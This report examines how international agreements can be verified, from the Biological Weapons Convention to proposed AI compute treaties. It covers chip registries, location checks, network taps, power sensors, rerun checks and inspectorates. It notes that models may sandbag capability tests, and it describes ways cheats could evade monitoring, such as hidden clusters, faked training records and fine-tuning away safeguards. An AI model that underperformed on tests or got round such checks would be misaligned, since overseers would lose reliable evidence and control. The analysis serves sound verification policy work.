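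The working group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*, so the outcome is still unknown in early December. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

Even if the talks succeed, they would not bring inspections, because the draft report proposes another working group, open to all parties, to discuss verification further. A United Nations transcript shows that in August delegates were negotiating a list of topics for the group, such as prohibited activities, quantities of agents, and equipment. A review conference in 2027 would have to approve the plan. The chairman warned that some decisions might otherwise have to wait for the next one, in 2032.

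### How the convention compares with 30 other agreements

Wan and colleagues tried to measure whether governments demand stronger checking for more dangerous weapons. Using a database of 31 agreements at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, they gave each a score from 0 to 100 based on six variables:

- how many verification mechanisms it has;
- how much access inspectors get;
- whether a third party or the parties themselves inspect;
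- whether inspections happen automatically or a state can delay or refuse them;
- whether it provides for national technical means;
- how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover.

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points more on average than those on low-risk ones, but there were large exceptions.

| Agreement | Score |
| --- | --- |
| START I | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
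| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | 48.82 |
| Open Skies (observation flights) | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

Wan and colleagues conclude that political conditions explain the exceptions better than the danger of the weapons does. Washington and Moscow had similar forces and similar reasons to demand inspections of each other. Treaties among many states tend to have weaker checks, even when the weapons are equally dangerous.

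The scores depend heavily on the weights. The number of mechanisms and the depth of access have a weight of 2.0 each, and automatic inspections and coverage have 1.5 each. Wan and colleagues do not state the other two weights, but the published scores are consistent with a total of 8.5 (the convention's 18.82 per cent is 1.6 divided by 8.5). That would leave only 1.5 for inspectors' independence and national technical means combined.

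Two hypothetical treaties show the effect. The first gets full marks on those two variables and 30 per cent on the rest, while the second gets zero on them and 50 per cent on the rest. With equal weights the first leads 53 to 33, but with these weights it leads only 42 to 41. Readers can change the weights in an online tool. Wan and colleagues say the link between danger and checking stays partial either way, but they print no alternative scores.

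The underlying coding may be a bigger problem. The Antarctic Treaty lets its main parties inspect any station on the continent at any time, yet it scores below a convention with no inspections. The scores came out of a two-day research event in April 2026 and are better treated as a rough sorting than as measurements. Still, the gap between the biological convention and the missile treaties is so wide that it would remain under most changes to the weights.

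### What the NPT had that the convention lacked

The NPT requires its non-nuclear parties to conclude inspection agreements by set deadlines. The biological convention has no such requirement, so the United States did not violate it by rejecting the protocol in 2001.

The NPT's negotiators could also turn to an existing inspectorate, the IAEA. Biological weapons had no such agency, so any proposal for verification also meant founding and paying for one. Other diplomats overcame this obstacle for chemical weapons, which the negotiators of 1971 had set aside. Those talks took until 1992, and the resulting convention created its own inspectorate, now based in The Hague. The convention's members must accept surprise inspections at 12 hours' notice, though none has ever requested one. Because of the delay, no treaty banned possessing chemical weapons in the 1980s, when Iraq used them on a large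 scale, but they are now subject to inspections that biological weapons still lack.

Chemical weapons were easier to inspect than biological ones, because an army needs tonnes of them and the ingredients are traceable. Nuclear material was easier still, because inspectors could weigh and seal uranium and plutonium and compare the amounts with a plant's accounts.

Nuclear suppliers could also refuse to sell. Canada would not supply South Korea with a reactor until it ratified the NPT, and few other countries could have sold it one instead. Fermenters and bacterial cultures are cheaper and many companies sell them, so no supplier has had that leverage. Suppliers' records can still be useful. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient used to culture bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. Iraq could not explain the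 difference, and in 1995 it admitted that it had produced biological weapons. The Security Council had imposed these inspections on Iraq after its defeat, and no party to the Biological Weapons Convention has ever accepted anything similar under the convention itself.

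## Checking AI compute: what can and cannot be monitored now

AI, like nuclear power, has a supply chain that depends on a few companies. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips, so governments can start by counting the machines and chips these companies produce. The uses of AI are harder to monitor, as they are in biology, because a rack of AI chips, like a fermenter, looks the same whatever its owner is using it for.

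Two 2025 reports examine possible remedies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed, describes six "layers" of verification. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues ask which kinds of agreement governments could verify and how soon. They make several worst-case assumptions, such as that developers can spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. They judge that governments could not verify rules on data centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort.

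An AI agreement might limit several different things. On the evidence of the two reports, they run roughly from the easiest to check to the hardest:

| Limit on | What outsiders can check now | What they still need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip stocks | Sales and shipments; individual chips, if inspectors have access | A register that includes chips already sold |
| Large data centres | Location and rough size | Access to the inside, and a way to find small or scattered sites |
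| Size of a training run | Little beyond the developer's own figures | Trusted sensors or records |
| Content of a training run | Very little | A secure place to repeat samples of the work |
| A model's capabilities | Test results for a model that the developer hands over | Proof that it is the model in use, and better tests |
| A model's use | The behaviour of public products | Records of private use |
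| Copies of the weights | Almost nothing | A way to find copies that have already left |

### What an inspector has to establish

Baker and colleagues deal only with "large-scale" computing, by which they mean thousands of high-end AI chips working for several months. Companies would declare the large clusters of chips that they own and the work they do on them. An inspector then has to establish four things:

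1. The company really did the work it declared.
2. That work obeyed the rules.
3. The declared clusters did no large amount of other work.
4. No large cluster is missing from the declaration.

Baker and colleagues adapted this scheme from one the IAEA uses, and the last two items correspond to diversion and undeclared facilities. A cheat will choose whichever of the four is easiest to get around, so excellent checks on three do little good if the fourth is weak. Nuclear inspectors were in that position before 1991. Small violations can also add up, for instance if a company hides part of a forbidden project in a declared data centre and part elsewhere. To allow for this, Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each check at half the overall limit.

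A layer, in their sense, is a set of similar methods that covers all four items. Three of the layers are technical: security features on the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. As an invented example, if two layers each miss a given violation 30 per cent of the time and fail for unrelated reasons, both will miss it only 9 per cent of the time. But if the same trick defeats both, the second layer adds no protection against it.

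### Counting and locating chips

A chip registry lists every AI chip and its owner, and it requires an identifier for each chip that is hard to copy. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, contains a secret cryptographic key that could serve as this identifier, although Harack and colleagues report serious doubts about how well such keys resist attack. If governments were content with occasional physical checks, a cruder identifier would be enough. One idea is to stick glitter to each chip and photograph the pattern.

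Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one, which would be a big job but a feasible one. By one estimate, Nvidia shipped almost four million data centre processors in 2023. Suppose a registry lists four million chips and 1,000 of them have disappeared. By the formula that nuclear inspectors use for sampling containers, an inspector would need to look for about 12,000 randomly chosen chips to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing.

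Inspectors can sample only chips that are on the list. For new chips, Baker and colleagues propose checking random samples from the factory until the chips are destroyed. Chips already sold are harder to register because someone has to trace them. A registry would show inspectors who owns how much computing power, but not what the chips do. Companies might tolerate that disclosure, but armed forces might not. The simplest registry needs little new technology, and Harack and colleagues advise governments to start tracking chips and chip-making equipment now, alone or in small groups.

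Location checks rely on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Network delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is, so a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, unless someone has copied its key. A missing reply is poor evidence that the chip has been moved, because AI chips often break down or go offline for maintenance.

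Even the rough location of a military chip may be too sensitive to reveal. Harack and colleagues suggest that a government could instead publicly take responsibility for the chip without saying exactly where it is, and let inspectors ask to see it.

Most of the political interest in location checks has come from American export controls rather than plans for a treaty. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on advanced AI chips sold abroad. That July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and mentioned the American calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors. By the end of the year, it had developed location software that customers could choose to install. This is a discouraging start for a method that both countries would have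 to trust, because Chinese officials first encountered it as something an adversary wanted to put in their computers.

### How much compute is a significant quantity?

An AI agreement would need its own version of the IAEA's significant quantity, along with an estimate of how quickly a cheat could reach it. The total computation in a training run is:

Operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

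An H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations (FLOP) a second with 16-bit numbers. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so this estimate assumes a utilisation of 40 per cent. A thousand such chips perform 4 × 10^17 operations a second and need about 289 days to reach 10^25 operations, the level above which European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. In 90 days, 100,000 chips perform about 3 × 10^26 operations.

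| Chips | Time to reach 10^25 | Time to reach 3 × 10^26 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 289 days | 24 years |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 2.4 years |
| 100,000 | 69 hours | 87 days |

If inspectors can account for 99 per cent of the work in a data centre with 100,000 chips, the remaining 1 per cent is equivalent to 1,000 chips. If the agreement forbids secret runs of 10^25 operations, those chips could complete one in less than ten months. If the forbidden size is 3 × 10^26, they would need decades. The whole data centre could complete the smaller run in about three days, so monthly visits would be useless against it, but they could catch the larger run well before it finished.

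Whether today's monitoring methods are good enough therefore depends heavily on where governments set the limit. At the bottom of the range that Baker and colleagues consider, a run using, say, 2,000 chips for three months would perform about 6 × 10^24 operations. They add that starting at hundreds of thousands of chips may be more practical, since frontier developers were already near that scale in early 2025. A limit that high would be much easier to check, but would leave all computing below it unmonitored.

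The analogy with plutonium is weak in other ways. The IAEA's figure rests largely on the physics of a bomb, but no physical law determines how many operations make a model dangerous, and the number falls as developers find more efficient methods. Operations are also an inconsistent unit, because an H100 performs about twice as many per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Governments could count chip-days instead (10^25 operations take about 290,000 chip-days in this example), but they would have to revise the figure for each new generation of chips.

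Inspectors can also weigh plutonium again if they doubt the accounts. They can check what a chip did months ago only if someone made a trustworthy record at the time, and most of the technical proposals are ways of making that record.

### Security features on the chip

Some chips can already produce part of the evidence needed to check how they are used. A feature called secure boot ensures that a chip runs only approved system software, which could include software that logs the chip's work. Confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed program on data that each keeps hidden from the other, and the chip signs the result.

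Together these features could produce what Baker and colleagues call workload certificates. A certificate would confirm that a particular model came from particular code and data, or that a particular model produced a given answer. The inspector would see the certificate and perhaps a test result, but not the weights or the training data. This could be the most exact method, because it records the computation itself instead of inferring it from outside signs.

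In a more aggressive version, the chip slows down or stops unless it regularly receives a signed licence. That would make even a hidden cluster useless for forbidden work, but it would also give whoever issues the licences power over a rival's computers. The inspected country could instead issue the licences itself while inspectors watched. The inspectors would still get the information, and most of the threat would be removed.

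The chip itself is hard to trust. Nvidia did not design the confidential computing on its Hopper chips, which include the H100, to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this technology. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with new software, but not most hardware flaws. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

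Harack and colleagues say that nobody knows how to examine the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. China would have to trust American designs, or the United States would have to trust Chinese ones, unless the two countries supervised production together and exposed some of their most valuable trade secrets. If designers began adding new verification features today, Harack and colleagues expect it would take several years for chips with those features to make up a meaningful share of the world's AI computing. Existing confidential computing could be used sooner, but an agreement between great powers would attract attackers much better equipped than those the technology was designed to resist.

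### Monitoring devices outside the chip

Separate devices avoid some of these problems. Engineers can add them to existing data centres and keep them simple enough for both sides to inspect. The devices do not need the most advanced chips, so the two sides could build them together in older factories.

A network tap records a sample of the data that passes between chips or servers. To protect secrets, it could release only a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change but does not reveal them. If inspectors later ask for the data, they can use the hash to confirm that the operator has handed over the originals. The tap could then help show that the declared work took place and that no large amount of other work did.

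Harack and colleagues think that devices of this general kind could take as little as several months of focused effort to design, build and install. That seems optimistic for any device that would be enough on its own to verify an agreement. According to Baker and colleagues, a tap that captures all the traffic between AI chips would require manufacturers to redesign proprietary equipment, some of which sits in the same package as the chip. Taps farther away capture less, and are useless if the traffic is encrypted and the operator keeps the key. Nobody has yet worked out how to use the recorded traffic to show that a cluster did only what its owner claims. Harack and colleagues leave open the cost and time of large-scale deployment, so their estimate is best read as the time needed to produce working devices.

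Power meters and other physical sensors are simpler and reveal less, but they give a much rougher answer. Baker and colleagues find no simple way to convert a chip's power use into a number of operations. Utilisation can be below 1 per cent or around 90 per cent, depending on the task and the software. One of their proposals is to count how long the chips were active and compare that with the time the declared work should have taken:

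Chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × best achievable utilisation)

Suppose a company runs 10,000 of the chips in the earlier example for 30 days, which is 7.2 million chip-hours, and declares a training run of 1.04 × 10^25 operations. If 40 per cent is the best utilisation anyone can achieve on that task, the declared run accounts for all the chip-hours. If good engineers could reach 50 per cent, the run would need only 5.76 million. The remaining 1.44 million are equivalent to 2,000 chips running for the month, and in four months those chips could carry out a secret run of 10^25 operations.

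An inspector who assumes 50 per cent will suspect honest companies whose software is slow, while one who assumes 40 per cent will miss a skilled cheat. Baker and colleagues propose offering slow companies engineering help and checking whether the pattern of power use fits the declared task. They still expect off-chip methods to suit only agreements in which a fairly small share of undeclared computing does no great harm. Precise accounts might also require making and installing millions of sensors, one for every chip. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

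### Repeating a sample of the work

Sensors can measure how much work the chips did, but the developer may have lied about what the work was. Inspectors can check by repeating some of it. During training, a developer regularly saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. An inspector picks two consecutive checkpoints at random, reruns the training from the earlier one with the declared code and data, and checks whether the result is close to the later one. For a finished model, the inspector can rerun a random sample of users' questions.

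If 5 per cent of the segments between checkpoints are false, repeating 59 segments chosen at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false segment. If only one segment in 1,000 is false, the chance falls to about 6 per cent. Baker and colleagues therefore also want less computationally demanding tests on every segment, and further tests for records faked to look like genuine training. They admit that these defences are rules of thumb and that a new form of deception might get past them.

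Rerunning honest work may not give exactly the same result. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and chips working in parallel do not always add in the same order. Baker and colleagues think developers can remove this variation when a model is answering questions, for instance by using whole-number arithmetic. In training, inspectors would probably have to accept small differences. Some experiments suggest that honest differences are small compared with the signs of cheating, but few such experiments have been done. One of the strongest tests requires the developer to fix a random order for the training data in advance, which is impossible when a model learns from data that it generates during training, as in some reinforcement learning.

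This method exposes more than any other, because the inspector's computer needs the weights, the code and the data, which are what a developer most wants to protect. Baker and colleagues propose a "trusted cluster" in which the inspectors supply and operate the computers in an inner room. The inspected country controls an outer room, where it blocks stray signals, searches people as they leave, and lets out only a short verdict. Harack and colleagues want a neutral data centre that works on a similar principle. They think a full scheme, with this data centre and monitoring hardware elsewhere, is possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. The data centre still needs a design that would satisfy both American and Chinese security officials.

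### Inspectors, employees and spies

Inspectors could visit ordinary data centres without learning much that is secret. They would check the layout, chips and cables, while the valuable information stayed inside the machines. Harack and colleagues compare this favourably with the INF Treaty, whose inspectors worked at far more sensitive sites. They also advise governments to keep military equipment away from AI data centres, so that it does not become a reason to refuse a visit.

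There are too many chips for frequent full inspections, so Harack and colleagues propose using inspectors to do a thorough first check, recheck equipment after repairs or when suspicions arise, and make random visits. Satellite images, suppliers' records and news reports can suggest where to look for undeclared sites, but they work poorly for small or scattered clusters.

People who work on a forbidden AI project know about it and could report it. Baker and colleagues count the contributors named in papers on three well-known models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. Builders, suppliers and maintenance staff would add to these numbers. Under a formal whistleblower programme, all employees would regularly visit an office that the inspectors control, for the same length of time, so that the employer could not tell who had reported something.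 Inspectors could also question staff within agreed limits and compare their answers. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say it is unclear how well they would work against a determined state.

Harack and colleagues are more doubtful because they think a government could staff a secret project with loyal people and keep everyone else away from inspectors. They would therefore not make an agreement depend mainly on personnel. The Soviet biological programme supports their view, since Biopreparat had a huge staff and still went 16 years without a senior defector. Soviet scientists had no protected way to talk to foreign inspectors, and having one might have made a difference. But an AI project needs far fewer people, and Baker and colleagues expect the number to fall as AI takes over more of the work.

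Governments already fund intelligence agencies, which can look for violations without the other country's permission. These agencies could discover a hidden cluster or a false declaration, but they cannot reliably follow every computation in a rival's data centres.

### What anyone has built

The most advanced trial in either report is a pilot in which the UK government's AI Security Institute worked with the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. It used confidential computing to run safety tests without exposing the parties' secrets. Developers have also released a limited form of workload certificate. These demonstrations are useful, but they were between partners who wanted them to succeed. A treaty would need equipment that keeps working even when a government, its chip designers and its AI companies all work together to defeat it, and Baker and colleagues found little research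 on that situation in early 2025.

In 2026 engineers were starting to test some of the missing parts. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with repeated computation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It is also working on power analysis and on ways to prove that a computer's memory has been wiped. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted racks of H100 servers with monitoring equipment so that a government-funded team can try to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. The field most needs this kind of evidence, but the firms' joint account describes work in progress and gives no results. One rack is also far smaller than a data centre with 100,000 chips.

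Complete compute accounting, tamper-proof server cases, the neutral data centre and a working system that combines several layers all remain proposals.

Monitoring hardware has received little funding. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of monitoring devices, and between $2 million and $10 million that a philanthropic organisation expected to give in 2025 for hardware mechanisms more broadly. Harack and colleagues' five-year estimate assumes a serious effort, and grants of this size are hardly that. Amodo reports that in July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development.

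### Why a model is harder to check than a chip

If all this equipment worked, inspectors would know which models a company had trained, on what data and with how much computing. They would still have to decide whether a model was dangerous, and they have no test for that comparable to weighing material or checking a serial number.

Tests are much better at showing that a model can do something than that it cannot, because a better question or an additional tool may bring out an ability that the testers missed. A developer could also train a model to do badly on purpose, and a capable model might do so without instruction. Researchers call this sandbagging, and Harack and colleagues list it among the open problems of model testing. Inspectors who count chips do not face a comparable problem, because a chip's performance does not affect the count.

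Sampling gives less protection here too. If a model refuses all of 3,000 dangerous requests drawn at random from some collection, testers can be 95 per cent confident that it would comply with fewer than one in 1,000 requests from the same collection. But someone who wants help with a weapon keeps trying requests until one works, rather than choosing them at random.

The tests cause a dispute over secrecy. If the developer sees the questions beforehand, it can train the model to pass them. If it doesn't see them, it can't be sure the inspector isn't using them to extract the model's secrets. Confidential computing could help by releasing only a pass or a fail. Harack and colleagues propose making the testing system open to both sides while keeping some of the questions hidden.

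Next, inspectors have to make sure that the model they tested is the one people use. A hash can prove that two files are identical. But changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, so a hash cannot show whether an unfamiliar file is a new model or a trivial alteration of an approved one. A developer can also change a model's behaviour after the test with a small amount of extra training, which is sometimes enough to remove its safeguards. This takes far fewer chips than the thousands that Baker and colleagues set out to monitor. They think on-chip features and network taps might catch it, but that power sensors and whistleblowers probably would not.

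Copies are a worse problem, and one that nuclear inspectors never faced, because plutonium cannot be copied. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. At the prices Baker and colleagues use, a two-terabyte drive costs about $90 and would hold 14 copies. Hardware could in principle encrypt weights before they leave a data centre, so that a stolen file would be useless without the key. But this would not protect copies that left before anyone installed the hardware, and there is no way to prove that none did.

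Inspectors could monitor how people use a model in large data centres by sampling users' questions and the model's answers. Baker and colleagues calculate that storing these records would add only about 0.01 per cent to the cost of running the model. Privacy is the greater obstacle, since the records could include medical details or state secrets, and some AI companies promise certain customers that they will keep no data. Monitoring would be harder outside data centres. Harack and colleagues expect that even after five years of serious work, governments would have only a limited ability to verify rules on AI-enabled weapons, because the weapons move around and armies do not want foreigners to examine them.

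## AI agreements proposed and signed before they can be verified

Governments could start registering new AI chips now, but they cannot yet verify how a rival uses its chips. Anyone who wants an agreement soon must therefore decide what states should sign first and what can wait. Proposals range from a modest system of checks that states could expand later to a near-total ban on large training runs, with inspectors in data centres from the start. Governments and AI companies have also made their own commitments, most of them since the summer of 2026.

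### Starting with a system that has gaps

The idea of starting with a deliberately incomplete system that includes legal powers to close its gaps later comes from Baker, who drew it from the nuclear record in 2023. Baker also wanted engineers to develop AI chip inspection methods that protect secrets, resist attack and have an acceptable cost.

Baker gives an optimistic example in which the leading AI countries require an independent safety auditor to approve certain high-risk training runs in advance. Another possible rule would stop training a large model if its ability to carry out cyberattacks reached a set level on an objective test. Both rules work only if somebody knows the run is taking place. A first system might therefore register only new chips and large data centres, and add checks on training later.

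Starting small would give officials and companies experience with inspections while the stakes are still low. Baker thinks they would find the burden tolerable. Nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. By Baker's rough calculations, inspecting the chips in data centres would cost about as much as states already accept for nuclear safeguards, or less. But governments gave AI security a fairly low priority in 2023, and Baker expected them to be less willing to pay for it.

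The legal power to close gaps would be harder to get. An AI agreement could let a council add inspection methods without new ratifications, but the US Senate or the Chinese leadership might refuse such an open-ended commitment, as West Germany and Japan probably would have in 1971. They might accept a narrower power, such as letting inspectors use better instruments at sites they already visit, as the IAEA did with environmental sampling.

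### A ban with inspectors from the first day

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would begin with something much stricter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which it published in November 2025, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would halt progress towards AI that is smarter than people at all mental tasks. The draft suggests these limits on the total computation in a training run:

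- Above 10^24 operations, the agreement forbids training.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers need approval, and officials monitor the run.
- Below 10^22, developers may train without approval or monitoring.

The draft's upper limit is a tenth of the level at which European Union law presumes a systemic risk. The draft would also forbid anyone to keep a large concentration of chips outside a monitored facility. It suggests a maximum of 16 H100s or their equivalent. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

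At 40 per cent utilisation, those 16 chips would perform 10^22 operations in 18 days and 10^24 in about five years. A hidden cluster of 100 chips, worth roughly $3 million, could complete a forbidden run in 289 days. If 100 chips were missing from a register of four million, inspectors would have to check about 118,000 randomly chosen entries for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one chip missing.

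MIRI's team argues that verification is practical because frontier development takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. That argument would work well for a much higher limit, but 100 chips could exceed the draft's limit of 10^24 operations. The low limit leaves a margin of safety, since a run slightly above it would still be far smaller than those behind the leading models, so inspectors might miss a few small violations and still catch a dangerous one.

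Intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips through sales records, electricity consumption, informants and short-notice inspections. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. They would mainly try to tell whether the chips were training new models or running old ones. Later, tamper-resistant monitoring built into the chips would allow fewer visits and let owners use the chips for more purposes. By contrast, the IAEA had narrow access in 1971 and gained wider access after the discovery of Iraq's programme.

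The draft also restricts research into better training methods, because developers could otherwise make stronger models with the same amount of computing power. In the approved medium-sized training runs, inspectors would check that developers used only methods from an agreed list. An unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. Governments would also interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers. MIRI's team thinks that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work, so governments could keep track of them. The research restriction still seems the hardest part of the agreement to verify, because a new idea leaves far less physical evidence than a cluster of chips.

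MIRI's team believes the whole scheme would be technically sufficient if it began today, but admits that political will is lacking and sets out a gradual path to the full agreement. It warns that delay will make monitoring harder, as AI hardware spreads, the chip supply becomes less concentrated and AI starts to speed up its own development. If so, governments that wait for better verification tools may leave inspectors with a harder job by the time the tools are ready.

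A council would govern the agreement. It would start with only the United States and China, partly because a small group can change the rules more easily. Members would respond to an open violation with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, and could then disrupt the offending project. These measures might stop a smaller country but would be much harder to use against the United States or China.

### Access to chips and a new inspectorate

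The researcher Haydn Belfield has proposed a regime modelled more directly on the NPT. Countries would regulate their own frontier developers, an international agency would certify that the regulation met a common standard, and only certified countries could import advanced chips. Access to chips would give governments a reason to join before anyone can verify every training run. Canada similarly used a reactor sale to make South Korea ratify the NPT.

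The incentive would work best on countries that have no other source of chips, and China is trying to end its reliance on foreign ones. Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, says Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips while they build up their own supply, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. He also believes China's chips are many years behind, so access to American ones may remain valuable for some time.

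*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, uses records of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties to suggest what a new agency with AI inspectors might look like. Rather than give the job to the IAEA, they would combine a body like the one that inspects chemical weapons, which has experience of working with industry, with a monitoring network like the one for nuclear tests. Their proposal came out of the Alva Myrdal Centre's research event of April 2026, which also produced Wan and colleagues' treaty scores.

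The network would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services, along with whatever companies volunteered. Inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely, and others after an unusual reading or a request from a member state. A large enough anomaly in computing would also trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so no government would have to accuse another. This is a sensible response to the record of the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members have never requested a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that governments tend not to request one when the suspected country has a powerful protector.

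The network would have to be very good at recognising normal behaviour. If it checked 1,000 data centres once a month and wrongly raised an alarm 1 per cent of the time, it would trigger 120 unnecessary inspections a year. An agency could manage that many visits, since the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities annually, but governments may not want to admit inspectors so often because of false alarms.

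Staff would be expensive too. Nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Paying 100 inspectors as much as those engineers would cost $50 million to $300 million a year, rather than $8 million to $13 million. The agency would also have to rewrite its procedures often, because AI capabilities change over cycles of six to 24 months. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave staffing, alarm thresholds and access rules for later. These are large omissions, and access rules took much of the effort in the nuclear negotiations.

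### Rules on military conduct

In September 2026, Melanie Sisson, an American expert at the Brookings Institution, and Tianjiao Jiang, a Chinese expert at Fudan University, published proposals to limit how armed forces use AI without restricting how models are trained. Both belong to a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes the proposals and reports that neither government has endorsed them.

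Sisson would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons, and would protect energy, finance and healthcare systems from autonomous attack. He wants a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments cannot use the term for different practices.

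These proposals are easier to sign than a limit on computing because they require neither country to slow down. But a foreign observer could hardly tell whether a person or a program had started a cyberattack. An accident might look deliberate, which is the main reason for the proposed hotline. Each side would quickly learn whether the other answered, and a government that had caused an accident would usually want to say so. A hotline can therefore be useful even when neither side trusts the other's promises.

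Chinese and Western researchers have also begun to work together on verification itself. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) try to turn general goals into specific, checkable claims. They divide the methods into those that rely on oversight, proof or infrastructure, and find that their maturity varies. They want the two countries to develop the tools in a way that both would trust, with more testing and more involvement from government and industry.

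### What turned the NPT's promise into inspections

Four features of the NPT help explain why inspections followed: a deadline for safeguards agreements, a named inspector, a duty to negotiate with that inspector, and a date for reviewing the treaty.

These features were probably not equally important. The same treaty also commits its parties to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline and provides for no inspections of that commitment. More than half a century later, the five nuclear powers in the treaty have no disarmament agreement among them. The Biological Weapons Convention obliged its parties to keep negotiating a ban on chemical weapons but set no deadline, and they took twenty years. That convention has also had regular review conferences, but it still has no inspections.

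A deadline and a named inspector therefore seem to have mattered most. Dozens of the NPT's parties still missed the deadline, but having one made their delay a clear breach. There are too few treaties to tell how much each feature contributed, but together they are a reasonable test for the AI commitments of 2026.

### Asking for tools and trusting companies

In the *Pacing the Frontier* letter of July 2026, employees of AI companies asked governments to prepare ways to slow frontier AI development. They asked for these tools to come before any limits, so the letter puts no obligation on them that anyone could check or enforce.

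Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, accept much of the request but are unsure whether slowing down would do more good than harm. Their main concern is the automation of AI research by AI. If governments needed to slow this automation, they would first define the point at which it poses severe risks. After that point, incentives would move companies' resources from the riskiest research to safety or the spread of existing AI. They warn that this plan will be impossible to carry out without preparation now. They also recommend faster work on verification so that countries that distrust each other can make agreements, but don't propose that anyone sign a limit before it can be verified.

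Some laboratories have promised to let outsiders observe how they train their models. In an essay on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to the arrangement, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match it. The technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that the evaluator would have the same access as an employee during a model's training. Checks would take effect when the model showed particular dangerous abilities.

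Outsiders could learn much more from evaluators stationed inside an AI company than from a power meter or a register of chips, and a company can start without waiting for new hardware. The evaluators resemble the permanent American monitors at the Soviet missile factory, except that no treaty gives the evaluators a right to be there. Zhao points out that American regulation does not require the arrangement. A company that ended it would mainly risk its reputation. Evaluators in California would also do little to reassure Beijing unless Chinese officials had some reason to trust their reports.

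The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has a similar weakness, since it is voluntary and the government cannot legally enforce it. The Associated Press reported that six technology companies had agreed with President Trump on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The external auditor makes the accord more than a statement of good intentions, but the companies do not have to accept the auditor's findings.

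### Laws that bind developers

The European Union has gone further than the companies or the White House. Developers of general-purpose AI models have had legal duties there since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. A developer whose model passes 10^25 operations must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

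The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The EU AI Act imposed a duty based on training compute when outsiders had no independent way to measure a training run, much as the NPT's negotiators set duties that could not yet be verified. The EU still relies heavily on developers to report their own figures, but it has a named inspector with powers to follow up, and the Act schedules a general review by August 2029 and every four years after that. The Act's main gap is that it excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes.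 This exclusion resembles the NPT's exemption for submarine fuel.

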